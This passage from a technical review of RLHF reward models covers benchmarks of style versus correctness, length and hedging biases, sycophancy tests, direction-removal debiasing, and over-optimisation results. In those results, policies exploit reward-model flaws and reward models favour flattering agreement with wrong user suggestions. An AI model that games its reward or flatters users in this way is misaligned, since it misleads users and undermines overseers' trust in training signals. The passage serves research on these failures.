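where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features. It keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. If h⁺ is 300, h⁻ is 100 and C is 100, then s is 0.4. GPT-4o rated the features with the largest positive or negative s for their relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 with the top rating.

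People checked GPT-4o's ratings on 500 random features. They gave the same rating as GPT-4o for over 80% and never differed from it by more than two points on the five-point scale. Most feature names have less support than this, but the people and GPT-4o read the same passages, which could have misled both. For example, GPT-4o described the highest-ranked feature as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. But the feature's s is 0.59, which means that it is more active in the chosen responses, and those should be the safer ones. It may instead respond to any discussion of such material, including a refusal that explains what is wrong with it.

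Shi and colleagues tested the 32 features by changing the training data. They used the features to find the pairs in which the chosen response was most clearly the safer one, swapped the labels of those pairs, and trained a new reward model. For a 1-billion-parameter model with 5% of the labels swapped, the RewardBench scores in per cent were:

| Pairs with swapped labels | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
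| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| Chosen at random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Chosen by score margin | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| Chosen by the 32 features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

The features evidently identify the labels from which a reward model learns about safety, and more selectively than the score margin does. But the experiment doesn't show that the original model's scores depend on these features, because the researchers intervened on the labels and didn't rescore the responses with any of the features switched off.

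*SteerRM* (2026) intervenes in an existing reward model at scoring time, without retraining it. It compares responses that differ in format to find features related to formatting, then suppresses those features. How researchers name features also affects whether such changes work. In experiments on language models, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that features had a surprisingly strong effect on the output when their names came from a different method than the one used for Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features.

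### A checklist for "this model rewards quality Q"

No single method is enough to establish that a reward model rewards a quality such as accuracy. Four conditions together would make a good case:

1. The score responds to Q when other properties stay fixed. For accuracy, a researcher can change one fact in a response, such as a date, and leave its length and tone alone. If a language model makes the edits, each response needs two rewrites. The result should include the size of the change in score as well as its direction.

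2. The score doesn't respond to stand-ins for Q. A confident tone is a common stand-in for accuracy. Suppose a correct answer scores 3 when it sounds confident and 1 when it sounds hesitant, while a wrong answer scores 2.4 and 0.4. Correctness adds 0.6 in either tone, so this model meets the first condition. But confidence adds 2, and the model gives the confident wrong answer an 80% chance of beating the hesitant correct one.

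3. Both results hold on new prompts. These should include new subjects and responses from language models that contributed nothing to the training data, because a reward model can learn to recognise the style of familiar ones.

4. The effect varies with context as Q should. "Canberra" is an accurate answer to a question about the capital of Australia and a wrong one to the same question about New Zealand, so its score relative to "Wellington" should reverse when the country changes. If Q is conciseness, a one-line answer should gain when the user wants a quick reply and lose when the user asks for a detailed walkthrough. A model that gives short answers the same bonus on every prompt is rewarding shortness.

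## Evidence on accuracy, conciseness, uncertainty and flattery

A reward model can reward one quality reliably and miss another, so accuracy, conciseness, honesty about uncertainty and resistance to flattery each need their own test. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tested six dimensions of preference separately and found that reward models often have difficulty capturing several of them at once.

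### Agreement with people and agreement with the facts

A reward model can be accurate in the sense that it gives the higher score to the response people prefer, or to the response that is correct. These differ when people prefer a wrong answer, which annotators sometimes do because they miss the error. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) measures the two kinds of accuracy separately with a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE).

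The first part of PPE consists of 16,038 pairs in which Chatbot Arena users voted for one of two chatbots' responses. The votes come from 6,120 people and cover 20 chatbots. The second part has 2,555 prompts from existing tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following, where a program can check each answer. For each prompt, a single language model wrote 32 responses, so a reward model can't find the correct ones by recognising a stronger model's style. The researchers dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct, then paired correct responses with incorrect ones.

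The best reward model in 2024, Athene-RM-70B, matched 66.6% of the human votes and picked the correct response in 69% of the other pairs. The second result leaves more room for improvement. Voters disagree with one another, so no model could match all their votes, but a perfect judge would always pick the correct answer. These are some of the results on correctness, in per cent:

| Reward model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Science | Coding | Instructions | Average |
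|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 77 | 79 | 59 | 68 | 62 | 69 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 62 | 68 | 55 | 74 | 62 | 64 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 70 | 65 | 57 | 49 | 63 | 61 |
| Longer response wins | 48 | 50 | 48 | 31 | 52 | 46 |

The last row is a baseline that judges by length alone. It scores 31% on coding, so always picking the shorter response would be right about 69% of the time, ignoring ties. Only one of the nine reward models in the researchers' table beat 69%. A score of 68% on coding is therefore weak evidence that a reward model can tell working code from broken code.

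Training data can make a reward model agree more with human votes without making it better at picking correct answers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compares reward models trained on many public datasets, including two sets of Chatbot Arena votes, one with 55,000 votes and one with 100,000. The model trained on the larger set matched more of PPE's human votes (69.4% against 67.1%) but picked fewer correct answers (60.3% against 64.0%). Both models did well on the human votes partly because those votes come from the same website as their training data. The model trained on HelpSteer, whose labels come from trained annotators, matched only 56.9% of the votes.

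Frick and colleagues also had nine reward models each label training data for a copy of Llama 3.1 8B. Chatbot Arena users then compared the resulting chatbots, along with a few unmodified ones, in 12,190 votes. A reward model's agreement with human votes predicted its chatbot's popularity better than its agreement with verified answers did, which is unsurprising because the human votes and the popularity measure both came from Chatbot Arena. When the researchers adjusted popularity for style, the correlations for human votes fell slightly and those for verified answers stayed the same. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the least popular chatbot of the nine, although the bottom four were too close to rank reliably.

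### When the wrong answer looks better

PPE uses responses as language models wrote them, whereas *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) deliberately makes style and correctness conflict. It has a good response and a bad one for each of about 1,300 prompts in chat, mathematics, coding and safety. GPT-4o wrote nearly all of them, except for the harmful responses to dangerous requests. In chat, the researchers had GPT-4o insert a factual error into a correct response, and people checked the result. In mathematics and coding, they sampled responses until they had a correct one and an incorrect one.

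GPT-4o then produced a concise version and a detailed plain-text version of each response, in addition to the detailed original with headings and lists. Pairing three versions of the good response with three of the bad one gives nine comparisons, in three groups:

- Easy: the good response has the more elaborate style.
- Normal: both responses have the same style.
- Hard: the bad response has the more elaborate style.

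In one example, the prompt is a question about Schrödinger's cat. One reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a response that correctly said the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the response wrong but lowered its score by only 0.01. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score by 0.19, so it scored higher than the correct response.

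The table shows three results from 2024 and two from 2026, in per cent. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained the last two models from the same base model, once on ordinary data and once after giving some training pairs more weight than others to reduce the effect of style:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
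| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary data | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted data | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 |

The Skywork model had the highest average score of nearly 40 models in 2024, but it did worse than guessing on the Hard pairs. It was right on only 28.4% of the Hard pairs in mathematics and 30.7% in coding. SOLAR has the opposite problem, doing better when the correct response is plainer.

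A higher Hard score doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become better at recognising correct answers. Suppose the score margin is the sum of two parts. The part that comes from content favours the correct response by 0.5 on average and varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 1. The other part is a fixed bonus for the more elaborate response. With a bonus of 0.7, the accuracies are

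- Easy: Φ(0.5 + 0.7) = 88%
- Normal: Φ(0.5) = 69%
- Hard: Φ(0.5 − 0.7) = 42%

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. These are close to the results for Gemma on ordinary data. If the bonus shrinks to 0.2, the accuracies become 76%, 69% and 62%. Hard accuracy has risen by 20 points, although the model judges content exactly as before. The reweighted Gemma model follows roughly this pattern, with a higher Hard score, a lower Easy score and little change on Normal pairs.

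Normal accuracy is therefore the best of the three for judging whether a model can tell right from wrong. It was between 65% and 75% for all the top 20 models in 2024. Wang and colleagues built their models from a 2024 base model and dataset, so their results don't show how well the best current models do. The Skywork-Reward-V2 paper describes its models, trained on 26 million curated pairs, as state of the art in robustness to length and formatting.

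Training data affected RM-Bench scores much more than PPE scores. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a model trained on 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes scored 58.4% on RM-Bench, while one trained on the preference data for a small Olmo 2 model scored 71.4%. On PPE's verified answers, their scores differed by only about a point. The model trained on Chatbot Arena votes seems to have learned a strong preference for elaborate style, which is consistent with the 19-point advantage that Movva and colleagues found for headings, lists and bold text.

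Liu and colleagues also compared explicit reward models with the implicit rewards of policies trained by Direct Preference Optimization on the same four datasets. The implicit rewards did better every time, by 2 to 5 points. But the explicit model did better on RMGAP, which requires particular styles, so which method is more accurate apparently depends on the task.

### Checking an answer or recognising its look

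A reward model could pick the correct solution to a mathematics problem because its hidden state represents whether the steps are valid, or because it has learned that correct solutions tend to have other features, perhaps being shorter, more orderly or more confident. A researcher could test this by making one step of a correct solution wrong and, in a separate copy, making a harmless change of the same size. If the model checks the steps, the error should lower the score more than the harmless change does.

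The Hard pairs in RM-Bench are strong evidence that style affects a reward model's scores, because more detail and formatting often changed which response scored higher. Nemotron-340B-Reward, which returns separate scores for correctness and verbosity, provides more evidence. When Liu and colleagues plotted these scores, the correctness scores of good and bad responses differed clearly only in the safety domain, and largely overlapped in mathematics and coding. So a score labelled "correctness" may not separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

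But style probably isn't the whole explanation. In the Normal pairs, both responses have the same style and usually the same author, yet most models do much better than guessing. Athene-RM-70B's accuracy on PPE also varies with the difficulty of the subject, from 79% in mathematics to 59% on graduate-level science questions. This would be expected if the model can sometimes detect whether an answer is right, but does so less reliably when the question is too hard for it. However, wrong solutions may contain superficial cues subtler than length and formatting, so even accuracy on Normal pairs can't prove that a model follows the reasoning.

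### Conciseness

A concise response is no longer than the prompt requires. Someone who asks how many minutes there are in a day needs one number, while someone who asks how compound interest works needs several sentences and probably an example. To reward conciseness, a reward model therefore has to judge length relative to the prompt. If it always preferred shorter responses, it would penalize the explanation of compound interest for being as long as it needs to be, and if it ignored length, it would score "1,440" the same as three correct paragraphs about the length of a day.

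A test that isolates conciseness would score several correct responses of different lengths for each prompt, using prompts that need different amounts of detail. The highest-scoring length should change with the detail needed. RMGAP comes close to this test, but its responses also differ in formality and other properties, so its results can't be attributed to length alone.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) asked the narrower question of whether extra length can make a reward model prefer a wrong answer. They tested five reward models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one that the Allen Institute trained for *RewardBench 2*, and one from 2023 based on DeBERTa, a small language model.

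They used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Llama 3.1 8B tried to solve each problem 100 times, and the researchers picked one correct and one incorrect solution. These averaged 171 and 184 words. The same language model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. This gives a triplet of a concise correct answer, a verbose correct answer and an incorrect answer. The table shows how often each correct answer beat the incorrect one, in per cent:

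| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins | Verbose correct answer wins | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | +34.2 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | −11.8 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | −13.9 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | −7.5 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | −25.0 |

The DeBERTa model can't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but it usually gives a much longer solution the higher score. The newer models usually score the correct solution above an incorrect one, but do so less often when the correct solution is made longer. Fein and colleagues attribute this bias against length to training data that developers had curated to remove a preference for long responses.

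Marking down a padded correct answer is an error here because the only alternative is wrong, though it would be reasonable if a concise correct answer were available. Part of the drop may still be justified, because the language model that expanded the solutions is fairly small and could have introduced mistakes, even though the researchers told it to keep the same answer. A single rewrite can also change more than length, which Reber and colleagues' second rewrite is meant to correct.

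On *RewardBench 2*, the newer models tended to give longer responses higher scores, with rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47, compared with 0.61 for the DeBERTa model. These correlations don't prove a bias towards length, because the longer responses may be better. But they do mean that the results on school mathematics don't show a general preference for short answers among newer reward models.

### Hedged answers

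A hedge is a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Ideally, a response expresses doubt when it is likely to be wrong and confidence when it is likely to be right. Fein and colleagues put this into an order of four responses to the same question:

r(correct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(incorrect, hedged) ≥ r(incorrect)

Suppose a reward model gives 3 to a direct correct answer, 2 to a hedged correct answer, 1 to a hedged wrong answer and 0 to a direct wrong answer. If a policy knows that its answer is correct with probability p, it can expect a score of 3p if it answers directly and 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p if it hedges. With this order, the policy does best by hedging exactly when p is below 50%. Now suppose instead that a hedge lowers the score by 1 whether the answer is right or wrong. The policy can then expect 3p − 1 if it hedges, so hedging is always worse than answering directly.

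The reward models were closer to the second case. Fein and colleagues tested them on multiple-choice questions about school mathematics, academic subjects, general knowledge and a mixture of reasoning tasks. When the correct answer contained a hedge and the incorrect one didn't, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. It fell by 9.4 points for the DeBERTa model and by 22.6 to 30.6 points for the newer ones. On the school mathematics questions, the newer models scored a hedged correct answer higher than a direct incorrect one only 25 to 47% of the time.

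When both responses gave the same wrong answer, the hedged one should have won because it is less misleading. In school mathematics, the newer models preferred the hedged response at most 6% of the time. The Allen Institute's model was an exception on the general knowledge questions, where it preferred the hedged response 63% of the time.

All the hedges in this test used the same vague sentence. Reward models may score a response differently if it explains what it is unsure about, such as a dosage that depends on the patient's weight, which is useful to the user. Some preference for directness is also reasonable, because a needless hedge makes a correct answer less useful. The clearest failures are therefore cases where the hedge affected the score more than correctness did.

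Each reward model also chose between answers ending with a statement of low, medium or high confidence. A good reward model should favour high confidence mainly on questions where it can identify the correct answer. The rank correlation between preferred confidence and correctness was 0.35 for Skywork's Llama-based model, the best of those tested, and close to zero for the DeBERTa model. So some of the newer models have information about how reliable their judgments are, even though they penalise expressions of doubt.

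Lamparth (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found that a length penalty shortened a policy's responses as intended but also made the policy overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. A plausible reason is that caveats add length, so the penalty discourages them.

### Flattery

A reward model rewards flattery, or sycophancy, when it scores a response higher for pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Sycophancy includes excessive praise, endorsement of bad decisions and agreement with factual mistakes. Agreement with factual mistakes is the easiest of these to test because the correct answer is known.

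Fein and colleagues first picked out the questions on which a reward model gave the correct answer the highest score. They then added a sentence to the prompt in which the user suggests an answer, sometimes the correct one and sometimes a wrong one. The table shows how often the reward model favoured the suggested answer, in per cent:

| Reward model | Wrong suggestion | Correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
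| DeBERTa | 63.3 | 60.2 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 43.1 | 84.0 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 23.7 | 95.9 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8 | 89.3 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3 | 99.6 |

The first column should be 0 and the second 100. The DeBERTa model agreed about equally often with right and wrong suggestions, although the test included only questions it had answered correctly without any suggestion. The newer models agreed much more often when the user was right, but the Allen Institute's model still abandoned a correct answer more than half the time when the user was wrong. Two of the models have the same Llama base but differ by almost 28 points in the first column, so the base model doesn't determine how often a reward model agrees with wrong suggestions.

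The test is stronger than one that includes all questions because it uses only those the model got right. A judge that doesn't know the answer might reasonably follow the user's suggestion. But a model may have picked the correct answer by a tiny margin or by luck, and it would then be sensible to give the user's opinion some weight.

The test also doesn't separate deference to the user from a preference for words that appear in the prompt. One could check this by having the user mention the same wrong answer without endorsing it, for example by asking why somebody else might choose it. If the wrong answer gained just as much, repeated wording would explain the result better than flattery.

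### Familiar writing styles

Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models trained on PRISM learned which language models usually win and apparently recognised them by style. Fein and colleagues looked for a similar effect in finished reward models. They took 4,800 responses from 24 language models and calculated how probable each response was under ten other or overlapping models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each of the ten, they subtracted the typical value for the other nine:

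relative familiarity = log probability per byte under this model − median for the other nine

A high value means that a response resembles this model's writing more than the other models' writing. The researchers then correlated this value with the reward models' scores.

The average size of the correlations was only 0.08 to 0.12, but some were larger. All five reward models tended to give higher scores to responses that were relatively probable under Qwen2.5 7B, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. The three Skywork models tended to give lower scores to responses that resembled those of Llama 2 chat models, with correlations of −0.08 to −0.21.

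Fein and colleagues call this a bias, but the evidence is only correlational. Qwen2.5 7B may assign higher probability to good responses than the older models do, in which case a perfect judge would show a positive correlation too. The results also don't show a simple preference for a reward model's own base. Skywork's reward model based on Qwen3 8B had a correlation of 0.06 with Qwen3 8B and 0.17 with Llama 3.1 8B. To show that style alone changes the score, researchers would need to rewrite the same content in the styles of different models.

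### Removing a direction from the hidden state

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove some of these biases without retraining the reward models. For length, they recorded the hidden state h at the last token for many concise and verbose correct answers. Subtracting the average for the concise answers from the average for the verbose ones gives a direction, which they scaled to length 1 and called p. To remove it from a new response's hidden state, they calculated

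h_new = h − (p · h) p

Here p · h measures how far the hidden state h extends along the direction p. The subtraction reduces that distance to zero and leaves everything at right angles to p unchanged. If the score is a weighted sum w · h, it changes by −(p · h)(w · p).

Suppose a verbose correct answer scores 1.0 and an incorrect answer scores 1.8. The hidden state of the verbose answer lies 3 units further along p, and the output layer gives this direction a weight of −0.5. This lowers the verbose answer's score by 1.5 points relative to the incorrect one. Removing the direction puts the verbose answer 0.7 points ahead instead of 0.8 points behind. Pairs of responses that don't differ along p keep the same margin.

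The researchers made a direction for hedging in the same way, from answers with and without the hedge. The table shows the results in percentage points. The length gap is the accuracy on verbose correct answers minus the accuracy on concise ones, and the hedging loss is how much accuracy falls when the correct answer contains a hedge:

| Reward model | Length gap before | Length gap after | Hedging loss before | Hedging loss after |
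|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.8 | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | −13.9 | −3.1 | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | −7.5 | −5.5 | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | −25.0 | −6.4 | 22.6 | 0.5 |

Removing the length direction gives causal evidence, as switching off a sparse autoencoder's feature does, because it changes only one component of the hidden state. It raised the newer models' accuracy on verbose answers by 2 to 19 points and hardly affected their accuracy on concise ones. The DeBERTa model's accuracy on verbose answers dropped from 83.7% to 46.6%, so it had been relying on length rather than on whether the solution was correct.

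The intervention doesn't prove that the direction represents only length, because verbose solutions also contain more explanation and repetition, and the average difference includes all of these. Results on other data make the length interpretation more plausible. On *RewardBench 2*, removing the direction that the researchers found with school mathematics reduced the DeBERTa model's correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07.

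After the researchers removed the hedging direction, the reward models mostly preferred direct answers on questions they had judged correctly and hedged answers on questions they had got wrong. But a direction can contain useful information as well as a bias. In the test with low, medium and high confidence, completely removing the confidence directions raised the correlation for Skywork's Qwen3 8B model from 0.18 to 0.39 but lowered it for the Llama-based Skywork model from 0.35 to 0.13. Removing half as much left the Llama-based model's correlation unchanged.

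The method also reduced position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of its place in a list of options. It worked best for the DeBERTa model, which strongly preferred the last option, but made little difference to some of the other models.

Removing the length direction lowered average accuracy on *RewardBench 2* only from 70.1% to 69.3%, and removing the hedging direction left it at 70.1%. The statistical test for harm was lenient, since it allowed a loss of up to five points, about the spread among the top five models. When the reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to school mathematics problems, removing the length direction raised average accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%. All of that gain came from the DeBERTa model, and the other four changed by 0.2 points or less. Solutions written by one language model may be too similar in length for the newer models' length bias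 to affect which one they pick.

Flattery was harder to remove. Fein and colleagues made a direction from answers that agreed or disagreed with the user, but removing it reduced helpful agreement along with harmful agreement. On the mixed reasoning tasks, Skywork's Qwen3 8B model accepted fewer wrong suggestions (16.0%, down from 36.5%), but on questions it had originally got wrong, it also accepted fewer correct ones (16.8%, down from 57.0%). For the Allen Institute's model, removing the direction increased agreement with wrong suggestions in school mathematics from 75.6% to 88.7%.

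A further test suggests why. The researchers trained a simple classifier to separate two kinds of response using only their hidden states, and measured its AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It separated verbose from concise answers almost perfectly in the four newer models. When it had to separate agreement with a wrong suggestion from agreement with a correct one, its AUC was between 0.49 and 0.77. If the hidden states hardly distinguish these two kinds of agreement, researchers can't reduce only the harmful kind by removing a single direction.

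## What happens when a system is optimised against the score

In most of the tests so far, researchers picked the responses before the reward model scored them. During optimisation, the score determines which responses appear. Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning therefore both favour responses that the reward model overrates.

Suppose a reward model gives an absurdly high score to one bad response in every 1,000. A held-out test of 500 pairs would contain about one such response, which could lower pairwise accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Best-of-n sampling would return such a response 1.6% of the time with n = 16, and 63% of the time with n = 1,000. Reinforcement learning can make these rare responses common, because each high score makes them more probable. The policy then produces responses unlike any that annotators judged, so training creates a distribution shift that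 no fixed dataset captures.

### A large reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect. Human judgments at every stage would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead of people and treated its score as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used the labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model.

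The smaller model's score kept rising, while the true reward rose, levelled off and then fell, which is called over-optimisation. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 responses, a 12-million-parameter reward model scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and its true reward was 0.48. The highest-scoring of 100 responses was about a tornado, with a score of 0.90 but a true reward of −0.34. The highest-scoring of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a true reward of 0.55. Single prompts are noisy, so the pattern is clear only in averages over many prompts.

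Random error in the scores explains part of the gap. Suppose a score is the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and the noise follow bell curves with the same variance. A response that scores 2 above average then has an expected true reward only 1 above average. Such noise makes the gains smaller than they look, but it can't make the true reward fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the training data, where a shortcut feature such as length may no longer correlate with quality.

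### The distance and the two formulas

The researchers measured how far a policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting policy. This is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the log ratio of probabilities used in the reinforcement learning penalty. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, treat as an upper limit. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gain in true reward:

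- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

A larger α means a larger gain at first, and a larger β means that the gain turns into a loss sooner. Both numbers depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-n sampling, the true reward peaks at d = α/2β and reaches α²/4β there. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the results are:

| Responses sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in true reward |
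|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, picking the best of 60,000 responses is hardly better than picking the best of 4. For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and falls back to zero at 7.4. In the experiments, reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, so d can't be used to compare the two methods.

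Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the policy could move further before the true reward fell. Reward models of every size learned very little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less true reward than the 1.2-billion one, but peaked at almost the same distance. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier and didn't improve the true reward at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

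Annotators may choose responses that only appear to be what they want, and the experiment leaves out this source of error. The large model and the smaller ones may also share mistakes, in which case the experiment would miss some of the damage from optimisation.

### Tests with people and newer models

When the task is coding, unit tests can replace the large reward model as the true reward. Frick and colleagues had reward models pick the best of up to 32 answers to programming problems, and many picked worse answers as the number of answers grew. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the true reward and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as Direct Preference Optimization.

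Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used ratings from people. They took texts that several people had rated, such as summaries and translations, and gave more weight to those with a high automatic score or a high rating from one of the people. They then calculated how the average of the other ratings changed. For small changes, the gain is

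A√KL + B × KL

which is Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, with A as α and B as −β. A depends on how closely the scores and ratings agree overall, and B mainly on whether texts with extreme scores are better or worse than that agreement suggests. Estimates of A and B from 30% of the texts predicted the gain on the rest better than A alone.

This supports the formula only for very gentle optimisation. The researchers tested it up to a KL divergence of 0.10, and even picking the better of two responses gives 0.19. When they trained a policy with Direct Preference Optimization, the gain was about half of what the idealised calculation gives at the same KL divergence. They measured that gain with a reward model, not human judges.

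Raychev and colleagues provide the most detailed recent curves, from policies that learned to write stories, and these show the same rise and fall. One policy, trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before giving its verdict, reached a rating of 803 and then dropped to 501. By then, a policy trained with a version of the same judge that had not learned from any preference labels was rated 542. Anyone who compared only the final policies would have concluded that training the judge had made it worse.

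Some of their other results differ from those of 2022. With judges that reason before scoring, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked after about 130 training steps and a 4-billion one after about 320, while smaller policies peaked near the end of training. Larger policies may therefore exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, although Gao and colleagues compared distances, not training steps. Policies also did better when allowed to move further from the start. Weakening the penalty from β = 0.1 to β = 0.002 raised the peak rating from 357 to 1,122.

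An AI judge gave all these ratings. In one of the highest-rated groups of stories, 94% began with the same line, which few readers would want. Raychev and colleagues also had a second AI judge compare policies trained with the two kinds of judge. In 42 of 80 cases, it preferred the policy trained with the judge that gives a verdict without reasoning first, too few to confirm the advantage the first judge had found.

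Better reward models can still produce better policies. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a policy trained with one of the new reward models outperformed one trained with an earlier Skywork model. The new models matched people's choices on 71.0 to 81.2% of a private set of pairs. But optimisation can strengthen an unwanted preference. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of rewards for robots, cites Shapira and colleagues (2026), who studied how RLHF amplifies flattery and found that best-of-n sampling shifted responses in the predicted direction.

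### A reward for length alone

How much of the improvement could come from a single shortcut feature? Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter Llama policies by reinforcement learning, once with a reward model and once with a reward that depends only on length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

L is a target length, such as 156 tokens. A response of 156 tokens then gets a reward of 1, and one of 78 tokens gets 0.5, whatever they contain. Simulated annotators, built from OpenAI's models, compared the results with the starting policy's responses. The table shows the win rates in per cent, where 50 means no improvement:

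| Task | Reward model | Length-only reward | Longest of 8 responses from the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions (WebGPT) | 58 | 56 | 48 |
| Technical questions (Stack) | 58 | 59 | 57 |
| Conversations (RLCD) | 63 | 64 | 52 |

The length-only reward reproduced 6 of the 8 points gained on general questions and all of the gain on the other two tasks. A preference for long answers among the simulated annotators can't be the whole explanation. On general questions, the policy trained for length averaged 118 tokens, compared with 230 for the policy trained with the reward model and 141 for the longest-of-8 responses.

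Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty helped. Padding a response with repetition would take the policy far from its starting point, so the policy may incur the smallest penalty by adding description when it writes more. Without the penalty, the length-only reward's win rate dropped to 53% on general questions and 51% on conversations.

They also measured how much the reward model's score rose among responses of similar length. Only 2% of the gain remained on general questions, 27% on conversations and 53% on technical questions. These reward models date from 2023 and strongly favoured longer responses. Some newer ones give lower scores to longer correct solutions to school mathematics problems, so the percentages probably don't apply to them.

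### Reward models that agree until optimisation

Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether reward models that score equally well on held-out pairs remain equally good when a system is optimised against them. They pretrained five copies of the same language model from different random starting points, then trained each copy five times on the same preference data. The 25 reward models with 3 billion parameters were almost equally accurate, averaging 71.4% on summaries (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on helpful answers (standard deviation 0.6 points).

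When two reward models from different pretraining runs each ranked the same 16 responses, their top choices differed more than half the time. During reinforcement learning on summaries, the reward models' scores for the policy's responses increasingly diverged, particularly when the penalty for moving away from the initial policy was weak. The preference data don't determine how to score unusual responses, so the scores depend partly on random differences in pretraining.

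If reward models make different errors, averaging several of them should cancel some of those errors. With best-of-n sampling, the summaries chosen by a single reward model beat those from the starting policy 85.3% of the time. Averaging five models from the same pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five from different runs raised it to 90%. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data, so it may have shared some of their errors. When the researchers used a separate language model as the judge, they found more cases in which reinforcement learning had lowered quality.

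Averaging the scores of several reward models doesn't correct errors that all the models share, so they may agree that a response is good and all be wrong. In the preference data for helpful answers, about 8% of both chosen and rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning against the averaged score, about 50% of responses were lists, and summaries had doubled in length.

### Accuracy and the spread of scores

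*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a positive but imperfect relationship between a reward model's pairwise accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. The relationship was weaker when the test prompts differed from those used to judge the policy. But Frick and colleagues found a negative correlation between top reward models' scores on RewardBench and the popularity of the resulting chatbots. *Personalized RewardBench* calls this discrepancy the "proxy gap" and reports that its own test predicts policy quality better than other tests.

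Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain part of the gap by the spread of scores. Suppose a policy nearly always gives one of two answers, each about half the time, and almost never writes gibberish. Two reward models score the responses as follows:

| Response | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Clear answer | 1.00 | 1 |
| Vague answer | 0.98 | −1 |
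| Gibberish | −1.00 | 0 |

The first model ranks all three pairs correctly. The second wrongly puts gibberish above the vague answer, so its pairwise accuracy is 67%. But reinforcement learning changes a response's strength in the policy in proportion to

probability of the response × (its score − the policy's average score)

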